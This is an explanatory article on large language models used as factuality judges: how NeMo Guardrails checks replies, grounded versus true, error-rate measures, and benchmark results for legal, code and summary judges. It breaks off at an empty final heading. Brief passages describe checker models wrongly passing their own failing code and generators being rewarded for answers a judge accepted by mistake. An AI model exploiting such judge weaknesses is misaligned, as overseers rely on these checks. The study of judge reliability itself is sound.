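# Relying on an AI factuality judge that can be wrong

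## What a factuality judge does and what its verdict means

A factuality judge is a large language model that decides whether a statement is true, or whether a given source supports it. The statement usually comes from another language model, the generator. The judge's verdict is either accept (yes) or reject (no). Developers use such judges because generators produce far more fluent false statements, called hallucinations, than people could check by hand. A judge is cheap to run, and developers can give it a new task by rewriting its instructions. However, it can accept a false statement or reject a true one.

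### The fact-checking step in NeMo Guardrails

NeMo Guardrails is an open-source toolkit from NVIDIA that sits between a chatbot's users and its language model. Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues introduced it in *NeMo Guardrails* (2023), along with a set of "rails" that check what enters and leaves the model. One rail, self-check fact-checking, is for chatbots that answer questions from a collection of documents.

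NVIDIA's current documentation, *Hallucinations & Fact-Checking*, describes how its toolkit checks a reply against evidence. The evidence consists of "relevant chunks", passages that bear on the user's question, which the toolkit retrieves or the developer supplies. Once the generator has written its reply, the toolkit gives a model the evidence and the reply in a prompt that asks whether the reply is grounded in the evidence and entailed by it, meaning that it follows from what the passages state. The prompt tells the model to "only use the contents of the evidence and not rely on external knowledge", and to answer yes or no. The code reference, NVIDIA's *nemoguardrails.library.self_check.facts.actions*, shows that the toolkit sends this prompt to the application's base model, which is normally the model that wrote the reply.

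Code then searches the model's text for keywords such as "yes" and "no". A yes becomes a score of 1.0 and a no becomes 0.0. If the score is below 0.5, the toolkit withholds the reply and sends a refusal instead. Because a yes/no answer can only produce these two values, the score doesn't measure confidence, and a threshold of 0.3 or 0.9 would block the same replies. NVIDIA returns a number so that this check has the same interface as other checks that produce graded scores. The check runs only on messages for which the developer has switched it on, so a reply that reaches the user may not have been checked.

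NVIDIA's documentation says that performance is "strongly dependent" on the model's ability to follow the prompt, and suggests using a purpose-built model where a general one does not follow it reliably. NVIDIA's *LLM Self-Check* also advises developers to treat the example prompts as a starting point and evaluate further before production use.

An experiment on a related task illustrates how judges can fail to follow such a prompt. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) told judges to grade answers strictly against a supplied reference answer, then swapped the reference for a wrong one of the same type, such as a different person's name. Half the answers matched the reference the judge was given and half did not, so blind guessing would score 50%. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o graded 98.5% of answers correctly with the original references and 49.8% with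 the swapped ones. The judges' main mistake was to reject answers that plainly matched the reference, because the reference contradicted what the model had learned in training. GPT-5 lost only 2.3 points on the same test, so newer models can be much better at this. Model size alone did not help, and neither more detailed instructions nor worked examples fixed the problem in the models that had it.

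### Supported is not the same as true

Under the NeMo prompt, the judge answers yes if the evidence supports the reply, but NVIDIA's documentation describes a yes as meaning that the reply is "factually correct". A claim is factual if it is true, and grounded if a given source supports it, whether or not that source is right. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025), which describes Google's suite of factuality tests, uses "factuality" for both properties, so a reader of a published score has to find out which one the judge was asked to check.

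A claim can match its source and still be false, as BBC journalist Thomas Germain showed in early 2026. He published a blog post ranking technology reporters by their skill at eating hot dogs, put himself first, and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within 24 hours, Futurism reported, ChatGPT, Google's Gemini and the AI Overviews at the top of Google's search results were repeating the ranking, though Anthropic's Claude was not. If a judge of the NeMo kind had received that post as its evidence, the right verdict on "Germain ranks first" would have been yes, even though the claim was invented. Even a perfect groundedness judge would approve claims that repeat errors in its sources. Some research on groundedness sets this problem aside. The labelling scheme in *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025), for example, assumes that the source document and world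 knowledge do not contradict each other.

The opposite case, a correct answer without support, is also common. Oumi, a company that builds judges, tested Google's AI Overviews on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. About 91% of the overviews written by Gemini 3 contained the correct answer, but only 39% were both correct and fully supported by the pages they cited. According to The Decoder, 56% of the correct overviews could not be verified from the linked sources, up from 37% with the previous model. Google says the study has "serious holes". Oumi checked correctness only for the question asked but checked support for every claim in the overview, so an overview with a well-supported main answer would fail the support test if it contained one unsupported aside.

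A few words in a judge's prompt can change which property it measures. In *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026) define two criteria for grading an answer against a short reference. An answer fails the groundedness criterion if it contains any claim that the reference does not support. It fails the factual criterion only if it contradicts the reference or includes a specific claim that is false. Under both criteria, a correct answer with nothing added passes, while a wrong answer or a correct answer with a false detail added fails. A correct answer with a true detail that the reference omits fails the groundedness criterion but passes the factual one.

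That case matters a great deal in practice. Valjakka and colleagues had people label 900 answers for factual correctness, then ran the same judges on them with each criterion in the prompt. Across the three generators, GPT-5.4 rejected 381 of the 499 correct answers with the groundedness prompt. With the factual prompt it rejected only 76, but the number of wrong answers it accepted rose from 4 to 47 out of 401. Claude Opus 4.7 changed much less, from 84 correct answers rejected to 54, which suggests that it was already applying the groundedness prompt more loosely. In a separate trial, the researchers removed the additional material from the answers, and the share of correct answers rejected under the groundedness prompt fell from 52.9% to 23.2%.

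### Other forms of judge

Checking a reply against retrieved passages is one of several designs. Many benchmarks have the judge compare an answer with a known correct one, as Oumi did when it used GPT-5 to decide whether each overview was right. A system can split a longer text into single claims, search the web for evidence on each, and report the share that the evidence supports. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) calls claim-by-claim checking a standard method but objects that such a score rewards a generator for saying little. A judge can also use no source and rely on what the model retained from training.

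NVIDIA's toolkit has a check similar to that last form for chatbots without documents. It samples two more replies to the same question and asks the model whether the original agrees with them. This measures consistency, so a generator that makes the same mistake in all three replies will pass.

Each design has its own bias. Judges without a reference answer tend to accept wrong answers as correct, according to the review of earlier work in *When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* (2026), while judges that rely only on references have the same gaps as those references.

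### Four outcomes and the rates that describe them

Any judge that outputs yes or no has four possible outcomes, two correct and two wrong. A false acceptance is a yes to a false or unsupported claim, and a false rejection is a no to a true or supported one. The table shows the four outcomes for a hypothetical judge, called the example judge, given 100 true and 100 false claims.

| | Claim is true | Claim is false |
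|---|---|---|
| Judge accepts (yes) | 95 correct acceptances | 20 false acceptances |
| Judge rejects (no) | 5 false rejections | 80 correct rejections |
| Total | 100 | 100 |

Sensitivity is the share of true claims that the judge accepts, here 95/100 = 0.95. Specificity is the share of false claims that it rejects, here 80/100 = 0.80. Papers that count a hallucination as the "positive" case swap the two names. Valjakka and colleagues do this, so their false positives are what we call false rejections here.

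Youden's J combines the two rates:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1

For the example judge, J is 0.95 + 0.80 − 1 = 0.75. A perfect judge has a J of 1. A judge that ignores the claim and answers at random has a J of 0, and so does one that accepts everything, because its sensitivity is 1 and its specificity is 0. GPT-4o had a J of almost exactly 0 on the swapped science references. In Valjakka's experiment, changing the prompt raised GPT-5.4's J from about 0.23 to about 0.73.

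The base rate is the share of claims that are false before the judge sees them, 50% in the table. Sensitivity and specificity are each calculated from only one column, so changing the mix of true and false claims does not by itself change them or J. It does change plain accuracy. If 90% of claims are true, a judge that accepts everything is 90% accurate but useless. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) describes a less extreme case from work at Meta, in which two judges looked for rule violations in a set where 8.3% of responses contained one. The second judge had higher accuracy than the first, 0.90 to 0.85, but a lower J, 0.49 to 0.61, and it missed 43% of the violations while the first missed 24%. The paper recommends J, or its equivalent on a scale from 0 to 1, for choosing a judge to compare models with. J weighs both kinds of error equally, so a developer who fears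 one much more than the other needs to see the two rates separately.

A real judge can be about as accurate as the example judge in the table but make the opposite kind of error. *Beyond Case Law* (2026), a study of question answering about statutes, had human raters re-mark answers that a judge had already graded. The judge and the raters both called 61.2% of the answers correct and 27.1% incorrect. The judge rejected another 10.8% that the raters accepted, and accepted 0.9% that they rejected, which gives a sensitivity of 0.85 and a specificity of 0.97. Overall agreement was 88.3%, close to the example judge's 87.5%, but this judge was too strict rather than too lenient. For instance, it rejected answers that were right but not specific enough. The "truth" in such a comparison is a reference label, the human verdict that the test treats as correct.

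### Why a yes is evidence and not proof

A proof would need a procedure that cannot output yes on a false claim. The example judge does so for one false claim in five. Its yes still carries information, and the two rates fix how much. The judge accepts true claims 0.95/0.20 = 4.75 times as often as false ones, so a yes multiplies the odds that a claim is true by 4.75. Where the odds end up depends on where they started:

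| Base rate (claims false beforehand) | Accepted claims that are false |
|---|---|
| 10% | 2.3% |
| 50% | 17.4% |
| 90% | 65.5% |

The same verdict from the same judge therefore provides strong reassurance when the generator is reliable but very little when it is poor. In the last row, most accepted claims are false.

There is reason to expect some false acceptances even as judges improve, because the judge is the same kind of system as the generator. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that a model's rate of generating errors is at least roughly twice its rate of misclassifying outputs as valid or invalid. The theorem uses a classifier built from the generator's own probabilities, so it does not give an error rate for a judge that answers a prompt. The underlying causes of error apply to such a judge more directly than the theorem does. For example,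 some facts follow no pattern that a model could learn. When Kalai and colleagues asked a leading open model for Kalai's birthday, it gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. A judge working from memory, with no better information about the date, has no sound basis for accepting or rejecting any of them.

The same argument gives some reason to use judges at all. Kalai and colleagues point out that generating a valid answer is in a sense harder than recognising one, since the generator implicitly has to judge every candidate answer. Good evidence also helps, because the judge can then read a fact instead of remembering it. The judge can still misread the evidence, fall back on memory as Lee and colleagues measured, or rely on a source that is wrong. Oumi, which sells judges, concedes that they "hallucinate and make reasoning errors just like Gemini". Rebedea and colleagues are similarly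 careful about negative verdicts, writing that a no from the NeMo check "suggests" that the reply may be incorrect.

### What systems do with a verdict

Developers use verdicts in four main ways, and an error does different damage in each. The first is scoring a model. For one of the FACTS tests, Cheng and colleagues have Gemini 2.5 Pro grade every answer three times against a known answer and average the results, so wrong verdicts shift a published percentage. The second is blocking individual replies, as in NeMo Guardrails, where a false acceptance lets a bad reply reach a user and a false rejection withholds a good one. The third is filtering data. To build their search test, Cheng and colleagues used an automated critic to discard question-and-answer pairs whose answers the source documents did not strictly support. Any bad pair that such a filter misses can stay in the dataset for everyone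 who uses it later. The fourth is training, where the generator receives a reward for each answer the judge accepts and so learns to produce more answers like it, including those the judge accepted by mistake.

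## How often factuality judges are wrong, and on which claims

The example judge accepts 20% of false claims and rejects 5% of true ones. Some real judges have lower error rates on both, while others accept more than half of the false claims in a test. The choice of model explains part of this range and the kind of claim explains much of the rest, so the same judge can be nearly perfect on one dataset and little better than chance on another. Most studies measure groundedness because a source document gives human labellers something definite to check claims against.

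### Five metrics on the same claims

*Verify with Caution* (Godbole and Jia, 2025) re-tested five factuality metrics (automatic scores of truth or support) on LLM-AggreFact. This public collection has 11 datasets in which people marked whether a document supports a claim. Two of the metrics were general OpenAI models that answered a prompt. The other three were versions of MiniCheck, a smaller language model trained only to check claims against documents. Splitting one dataset into its four parts gave 14 sets of claims, and the table shows average error rates over these sets.

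| Metric | Unsupported claims accepted | Supported claims rejected |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4-turbo | 34.1% | 12.1% |
| Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B | 30.6% | 16.0% |
| MiniCheck-FlanT5 | 30.6% | 23.8% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 34.7% | 21.0% |
| MiniCheck-RoBERTa | 24.4% | 29.0% |

On average, all five were worse than the example judge on both kinds of error, but error rates varied widely between datasets. GPT-4-turbo accepted 14.5% of the unsupported claims in a set of fact-checked ChatGPT answers and 71.2% in a set of news summaries. The news set treats each summary of about three sentences as one claim, so a single wrong detail makes the whole summary unsupported. This probably explains some of the difference.

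LLM-AggreFact's leaderboard ranks metrics by balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, which is J rescaled so that chance is 50%. GPT-4-turbo scored 76.9% and Bespoke-MiniCheck 76.7%, but they often flagged different claims. Godbole and Jia found that, of the claims at least one metric flagged as unsupported, both flagged fewer than half on five of the 14 sets and fewer than 65% on nine. A developer who reads the flagged claims to learn what a generator gets wrong would therefore see different mistakes depending on the metric.

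Judges with equal overall scores can also differ in which kind of error they make more often. On ExpertQA, a set of answers to specialists' questions, GPT-4-turbo and Bespoke-MiniCheck both had a balanced accuracy of about 60%. GPT-4-turbo accepted 68% of the supported claims and rejected 53% of the unsupported ones, while Bespoke-MiniCheck accepted 53% and rejected 67%.

These leanings distort the score a metric gives a whole system. In one set of dialogue summaries, people found 19.2% of a generator's claims unsupported. GPT-4-turbo flagged 6.3% and MiniCheck-RoBERTa flagged 31.4%, although both had a balanced accuracy of almost 69% on that set. The gap widened when Godbole and Jia counted whole summaries, because one unsupported claim is enough to fail a summary. People found an unsupported claim in 49.0% of that generator's summaries, GPT-4-turbo in 19.2%, and MiniCheck-RoBERTa in 78.8%.

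The metrics were somewhat more reliable for comparing generators than for estimating how often each one is wrong. GPT-4-turbo misjudged 26% of the pairs of generators and Bespoke-MiniCheck misjudged 20%, either by finding a statistically significant difference where the human labels showed none or by missing one that they did show. But when the human labels showed that one generator was significantly better, no metric found the other significantly better.

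### Copied words and scattered evidence

Godbole and Jia also measured how closely each claim's wording followed its source, using the share of the claim's two-word sequences that also appear in the document. Among summaries and long answers, the metrics caught only about half of the unsupported claims with high overlap. They also rejected supported claims more often when the overlap was low. The metrics are thus likely to accept a sentence copied from the source with one detail changed, and may reject a faithful paraphrase. As a result, a generator that writes in its own words can get a lower score than one that copies.

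Judges can also wrongly reject a claim when its evidence is in distant parts of a document. A metric with a short input limit has to split a long document into chunks, and it accepts a claim if any single chunk supports it. There may be no such chunk for a claim that combines a fact from the first page with one from the ninth. Godbole and Jia tested this by running Bespoke-MiniCheck on whole documents and again on chunks of 500 tokens, or word pieces. On a set of Wikipedia claims, chunking raised false rejections from 15.7% to 35.7%, while false acceptances fell from 13.7% to 9.8%. Most current judges can read far longer inputs, but a judge that sees only retrieved passages, as in NeMo Guardrails, can make the same mistake if the search finds only one of the two facts.

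Ramprasad and Wallace (2024) tested more directly whether factuality metrics respond to meaning or to surface features. In *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?*, presented at NeurIPS 2025, they trained a small classifier to predict human labels from surface features alone, such as word overlap. They called a summary easy if the classifier was confidently right about it and hard if it was confidently wrong. All six metrics they tested, including GPT-4o-mini with a scoring prompt, did worse on the hard summaries. Some of that drop may come from errors in the human labels, since a mislabelled summary is more likely to end up in the hard group.

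Ramprasad and Wallace's second experiment avoids that problem. It paired summaries containing an error with versions in which a person had corrected only that error. They also had GPT-4 rewrite summaries without changing their meaning. A good metric should score the corrected version higher and give the rewrite nearly the same score as the original. Several specialised metrics' scores changed more for the harmless rewrites than for the corrections. MiniCheck, for example, often lowered its score when a sentence saying that someone "mistakenly believed" a test was on a certain day was reworded to say that they did not realise it was not on that day. Some metrics also gave higher scores after the researchers appended sentences with no content. GPT-4o-mini did best in this experiment, consistently scoring the corrected versions higher and otherwise keeping its scores fairly stable.

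Ramprasad and Wallace gave GPT-4o-mini altered Wikipedia articles that supported a false claim and contradicted the true one. It scored the unsupported claim above the supported one in 3.1% of cases, compared with 0.2% when the articles were accurate. This effect was much smaller than the one for GPT-4o, whose grading fell to chance when reference answers were swapped. The tasks differ, though, because GPT-4o-mini only had to score one claim above the other, not give a correct yes or no on each.

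### Prompted judges compared with older methods

The alternatives to a prompted judge are often worse. In *Evaluating Evaluation Metrics*, Kulkarni, Zhang and colleagues (2025) applied several kinds of metric to text generated by 37 language models, with GPT-4 as the only general LLM judge. On existing datasets with human labels, GPT-4's weighted F1 averaged 0.74 and ranged from 0.66 to 0.84. This score accounts for both missed errors and false alarms, and its chance level here is 0.50 to 0.56. A classifier trained on dialogue scored 0.83 on one set of dialogues and 0.49 on another, so a detector can do no better than chance even on material that looks similar to its training data.

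Kulkarni and colleagues also found that measures of agreement can mislead. Two weak metrics labelled every response in two datasets a hallucination. Because most of those responses were hallucinations, the weak metrics' correct verdicts largely coincided with GPT-4's, even though the weak metrics' J would have been 0.

Word-overlap scores such as ROUGE, which researchers designed for grading summaries, do especially badly on short answers. Janiak, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Progress*, had three people check each of 200 answers that Mistral-7B had given to questions from Google searches. ROUGE and a GPT-4o-mini judge each caught 95.7% of the wrong answers, but 60% of the answers ROUGE flagged as wrong were correct, compared with 26% of those the judge flagged. ROUGE penalises a right answer for being longer than the reference or worded differently. The sample deliberately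 included many cases where the two methods disagreed, so these percentages don't apply to ordinary answers, but the judge was usually right when the two conflicted.

That choice of grader affected published research, because many papers on hallucination detection used ROUGE to decide which answers were wrong. One detection method, based on how low a probability the generator assigned to its own words, was tested on Mistral's answers to the same question set. It scored 0.852 with ROUGE as the grader and 0.584 with the GPT-4o-mini judge, where 0.5 is chance.

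### What labelled examples add

In *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025) found that the difficulty of the dataset affected accuracy more than the choice among leading judges did. Using the same prompt, GPT-4o had a balanced accuracy of 85.1%, 81.6% and 80.4% on three sets of summaries, but 62.5% on a fourth, FaithBench. FaithBench contains ten models' summaries of each of 75 articles, and its creators picked articles on which existing detectors often disagreed. GPT-4o was one of those detectors, so its score may be unfairly low. But o3-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model that was not used in the selection, reached only 68.8% on FaithBench with its best prompt.

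The same paper introduces FaithJudge, a method that shows the judge the other nine summaries of the same article, with the hallucinations that people marked in them, before it assesses a summary. This raised o3-mini's balanced accuracy on FaithBench to 84.0%. The judge accepted 176 of 203 consistent summaries (a sensitivity of 0.87) and rejected 322 of 396 with an unwanted hallucination (a specificity of 0.81). On another collection, the method raised balanced accuracy from 75.1% to 85.1% for business descriptions written from structured data, and from 81.6% to 85.4% for question answering.

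Those figures leave out the summaries that people found hardest to classify. Of these, 84 contained details that annotators called benign, meaning true but absent from the article. FaithJudge accepted 50 of the 84 and rejected 34, so even with examples in the prompt it did not treat true but unsupported details consistently.

FaithJudge requires human labels for several responses to the same source. This is practical for a leaderboard that gives every new model the same articles, but a chatbot that answers from constantly changing documents will rarely have such labels.

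### Legal claims: contradiction and missing support

A claim can be unsupported because its source contradicts it or because the source never mentions it. *When Citations Mislead?* (Demir and Canbaz, 2026) measures the two separately on legal text. Its dataset, PARCEL, uses 85 decisions of New York's highest court from 2024 and 2025. The claims imitate the short bracketed notes that lawyers put after a citation to explain what the case decided. A language model wrote 849 supported notes and then altered them, for example by reversing the outcome or adding a plausible detail that the court never mentioned. The result was 3,396 claims. Each AI judge received the full decision and one claim, and answered "supported", "refuted" or "not found".

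| Judge | Contradicted claims accepted | Claims with missing support accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| GLM-4.7 | 1.2% | 9.6% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 2.4% | 8.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | 3.0% | 12.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 6.7% | 13.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 9.1% | 11.7% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 4.4% | 48.8% |

Every judge accepted a larger share of the claims the decision didn't mention than of the claims it contradicted. This is probably because a judge can reject a contradicted claim after finding one conflicting passage, but to reject an unmentioned claim it must establish that nothing in the whole decision supports it. Llama 3.3 was the most extreme case, catching over 95% of the contradictions but accepting nearly half of the unmentioned claims. This gap is hard to see from its overall accuracy of 81%.

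The AI judges did worst on invented citations. When a claim referred to a relevant precedent that the decision did not cite, they gave the right label 72% of the time on average, and Llama 3.3 did so only 24% of the time. Among the contradictions, the AI judges did worst (86%) when a claim attributed the majority's view to a dissenting judge or the reverse. They did much better (97%) when a claim altered a legal condition, such as changing "admissible if" to "admissible regardless of".

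PARCEL's results call for caution for two reasons. Gemini 3 Flash, the best judge, also helped to build the dataset, which may have improved its score. And PARCEL labels each claim according to how it was made, so a label can be arguable. One claim described an appeal as concerning "leaving the scene of a personal injury accident". The court's decision gave only the section number of the traffic law that makes this a crime. Most AI judges answered "supported", which the dataset counts as an error because the words are not in the decision. A lawyer might well agree with the AI judges. But Demir and Canbaz are right that a judge that fills gaps from memory will also do so when its memory is wrong.

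*Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) describes a more serious version of the same error. Its models had to check whether the cited page of a legal authority supported a proposition. They found obvious mistakes easily, but relied more on whether the page was about the right topic than on whether it supported the point. In about two-thirds of the wrong page references they missed, they claimed that the page "expressly states" supporting text that was not there. A prompt that directed the models to the page's actual content caught more of the errors, but also raised the false alarm rate on correct citations by 1.0 to 24.7 percentage points. The prompt therefore made the models more likely to reject any citation, not better at telling good citations from bad.

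### Invented code

Code allows a stricter test, because researchers can run it to check whether it works. In *DELULU*, Erfanian, Troncoso and colleagues (2026) collected 1,951 gaps in real programs across seven languages. Each gap has a correct completion and a false one that differs in one invented element, such as a method that does not exist. The researchers ran both versions of every program and kept only the pairs in which the correct version worked and the false one failed with the expected error. Eight judges then assessed each completion separately.

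| Judge | Correct code rejected | Invented code accepted | Both verdicts right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 1.8% | 6.2% | 92.1% |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 3.1% | 8.8% | 88.2% |
| Claude 4.6 Sonnet | 1.2% | 13.0% | 85.8% |
| GPT-5.4 | 3.8% | 13.5% | 82.8% |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 5.9% | 16.4% | 77.9% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 10.6% | 15.1% | 74.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 13.1% | 19.7% | 67.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 20.9% | 28.4% | 52.3% |

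All eight judges accepted invented code more often than they rejected correct code. Every judge did best on undefined variables, which it could detect by reading the surrounding program. Five of the eight, including the two strongest, did worst on imports, the lines that load outside software. Claude 4.5 Opus got both verdicts right for 98.1% of the undefined variables and 83.4% of the imports. One invented import loads "DeepClassifier" from a non-existent part of the real library scikit-learn. The name follows the library's conventions and nothing else in the file shows that it is invented, so the judge has to know what the library contains. This resembles the birthday example of Kalai and colleagues.

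These rates are probably higher than they would be for the same judges on everyday code, because Erfanian and colleagues kept samples that had fooled an earlier panel of judges, and a model instructed to make the invented elements plausible wrote them. GPT-5.2-Codex was on that panel, so the dataset may be harder for it than for the Claude models.

### Other results from 2026

Claude Opus 5.5 is the most recent judge here with published error figures. *Beyond fabrication* (2026) used it to check whether numbers in papers written by AI research agents could be traced to recorded entries. It accepted 97% of the traceable numbers, but 11 of the 102 numbers it accepted were not traceable. A simple rule-based program had already certified 52 of the 102, and 51 of those were traceable. A judge was needed for the other 50, but only 80% of them were traceable, so they accounted for 10 of Claude's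 11 wrong acceptances.

Results for other recent models depend on whose labels count as correct. *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026) compared three judges with two human annotators, who labelled different samples. Gemini 3 Flash agreed with the first annotator 90.2% of the time and the second 95.0%, compared with 82.4% and 94.1% for GPT-5.2 and 80.4% and 90.1% for Grok 4.1 Fast. In the first sample, GPT-5.2 flagged 12 claims that the annotator considered supported. The paper attributes this to GPT-5.2 applying a rule against overstatement more strictly than the annotator did, so the mismatch is as much a difference in standards as an error. In the second sample, Gemini missed none of the 46 unsupported claims and GPT-5.2 missed one.

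The ranking of judges can change with the question. *Do You Need a Frontier Model as a Citation Verifier?* (2026) tested eight judges on citations in AI-written research reports. GPT-5-mini had an F1 of 0.908 when judging whether a source was relevant, while the larger Claude Sonnet 4.6 had only 0.700. Scores on the harder question of whether the source supported the claim ranged from 0.649 for GPT-OSS-120B to 0.750 for Claude Opus 4.6, but the differences were within the margin of error, so a more expensive judge gave no clear advantage.

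Open models used as judges can also make opposite errors, with one withholding many good answers and another letting many bad ones through. In *An Experimental Study of Hybrid Retrieval, NLI and Open-source LLMs* (2026), which covers scientific claims, Qwen3 failed to accept 289 of 858 supported claims but accepted only 2 of the 152 claims that the evidence contradicted. Mistral accepted 57 of the contradicted claims.

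Metrics still give different estimates of how much of a system's output is unsupported. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examined 2,000 claims from Reddit Answers, an AI search tool. MiniCheck flagged 28.8% of them as unsupported and an LLM judge flagged 11.0%. Both flagged 8.7% and at least one flagged 31.1%, so they agreed on only slightly more than a quarter of the flagged claims. The paper does not give a true rate. Finance had the highest share of unsupported claims under both methods, which suggests that a comparison between subjects can hold across methods even when the percentages differ.

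### What better models have fixed

The fairest way to measure progress is to compare older and newer judges on the same test. On Erfanian's code, GPT-5.4-mini made about half as many errors of each kind as GPT-4o-mini. On PARCEL, Gemini 3 Flash accepted 3.5% of all unsupported claims, compared with 10.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, but the newer model helped build the dataset, which may exaggerate the gain. Judges have become particularly good at accepting correct material. Six of the seven legal judges accepted at least 98% of the supported claims when given entire court decisions as the source, which many older metrics would have had to split into chunks.

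False acceptances have fallen more slowly and remain most common when the source doesn't cover a claim or the judge lacks the knowledge to check it. It is less clear whether the newest judges still favour copied wording, because Godbole and Jia's overlap analysis used models from 2024 or before. The legal judges' reliance on topic suggests that some related shortcut remains.

Generators still make many errors for judges to catch. *GauntletScore* (2026) reports that on Vectara's summarisation leaderboard in October 2026, the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI had hallucination rates between 6.5% and 19.2%. GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a lower rate than all four, at 5.6%. These are error rates for the generators, but the leaderboard has traditionally used an automatic detector to identify hallucinations, so the detector's own errors affect them too.

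### Why an error rate does not carry over

A judge's specificity does not depend on the base rate, but it does depend on which kinds of false claim the judge sees. Its overall rate of false acceptance is a weighted average:

overall rate = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + …

Here each f is the rate for one kind of false claim, and each w is that kind's share of the false claims. PARCEL has two contradicted claims for every one with missing support. With those weights, Llama 3.3 accepts (2 × 4.4% + 48.8%) / 3 = 19.2% of the false claims, almost the same as the example judge's rate. Suppose a company uses it to check a chatbot, and 90% of the chatbot's false claims lack support in its sources while 10% contradict them. If the rate for each kind stays the same, Llama 3.3 will accept 0.1 × 4.4% + 0.9 × 48.8% = 44.4% of the false claims. For GLM-4.7, the same change raises the rate from 4.0% to 8.7%.

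The error rate for each kind of claim also varies with the subject, the length of the source and how plausible the false claims are. Test designers often choose claims that existing judges get wrong, as in FaithBench and the code dataset, so the measured rates are higher than they would be in ordinary use. Tests with artificial errors can produce rates that are too low if those errors are easier to spot than the ones a generator makes naturally. The measured rates also depend on the human labels, which contain mistakes, and on the prompt, which sets the standard the judge applies.

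GPT-5.4's results show how much these differences can affect a single model. The first two rows come from the experiment by Valjakka and colleagues, who changed only the prompt, and the third comes from Erfanian and colleagues.

| Material and prompt | Correct items rejected | Wrong items accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Short answers, groundedness prompt | 76.4% | 1.0% |
| Short answers, factual prompt | 15.2% | 11.7% |
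| Code completions | 3.8% | 13.5% |

GPT-5.4 rejected about one in 26 correct code items but three in four correct short answers when given the groundedness prompt. A developer who had seen only the code result would have underestimated how often it rejects correct short answers.

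## Using the same model, another model or a panel as the judge

A developer can have the generator check itself, use a different model as the judge, or take a vote among several models. A judge is only useful if it catches the generator's mistakes. If both learned the same wrong fact in training, the judge will accept it, however accurate it is on other claims. The choice of judge therefore depends partly on whether its errors are independent of the generator's, meaning that a mistake by one does not make a mistake by the other more likely.

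### Checking a model against its own answers

NVIDIA's toolkit uses a variant of a method called SelfCheckGPT to compare a reply with two more replies to the same question. If the replies are inconsistent, the toolkit can replace the original with "I don't know the answer to that" or warn the user that it may be inaccurate.

The check works when a model is guessing, because guesses tend to vary. The model that gave Kalai and colleagues three different birthdays would probably have failed it. But a model that learned a wrong date from a widely copied web page will give the same date each time and pass. If a model gives the same wrong answer 90% of the time, both further replies will repeat it in 81% of cases. The check can also reject a correct answer that the model gives only some of the time.

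A model can often repeat the same mistake. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed sets of 50 answers to the same question from models in OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family. On GPQA Diamond, a collection of hard science questions with four options, 77% of GPT-4.1's sets had at least 80% of the answers in agreement. The majority answer was wrong in 48% of those high-agreement sets. The smaller GPT-4.1-mini was about as accurate overall but less consistent, and its majority answer was wrong in 36% of its high-agreement sets. A model can repeat itself more easily with four options than on an open question, and Ding found that some of the agreement came from a preference for certain option positions. Newer models get more of these questions right, so 48% is not a current error rate.

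### Judges and their own output

A developer can ask the generator to judge a single answer of its own, as NeMo's fact-checking step normally does. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) tested 12 models on yes/no verdicts that a program could check. In one test, each judge decided whether a piece of code would pass a given test, and the researchers checked the verdict by running the code. Claude 4.5 Sonnet was 1.8 times as likely to wrongly pass its own failing code as failing code from unrelated models. The ratio was 6.0 for GPT-oss-120B and 20 for GPT-5. GPT-5 was also the most accurate judge in the test, with 97% of its verdicts correct, so high overall accuracy can hide a serious weakness in judging the model's own work.

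On simpler instructions, such as "no commas", the ratio was above 1 for 11 of the 12 judges, but the difference was statistically significant for only two. On a medical benchmark with more subjective criteria, GPT-5 scored its own answers about 4 points higher than a panel of judges did.

These results do not prove that judges recognise and favour their own writing. GPT-5 rarely fails a coding test, so its failures probably contain bugs that it has trouble detecting, while weaker models also make mistakes that are easier to detect. Pombal and colleagues report that the bias remains after they control for difficulty, but the ratio itself compares failures on different problems.

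Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, separated the two explanations. They took cases where a judge had to choose between its own worse answer and another model's better one, and replaced the judge's answer with an equally poor answer to the same question from a third model. If the judge chose the third model's answer just as often, the cause was poor judgement on that question rather than self-preference. Across 16 models and nine datasets, poor judgement accounted for an average of 89.6% of the apparent self-preference, and about half of the earlier findings lost statistical significance. Some judges still had a clear bias after the correction. Gemma 2 9B's preference for its own worse answers fell from 43.5% to 22.9%. Most of the judges tested were older models such as Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5.

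Either explanation is a problem for someone using a model to check itself, but they need different remedies. Hiding the author's name could stop a judge from favouring a familiar model, but it cannot help the judge notice a mistake it would have made itself. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did, even with the authors' names hidden. Revealing the names slightly reduced the effect.

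### How often two models make the same mistake

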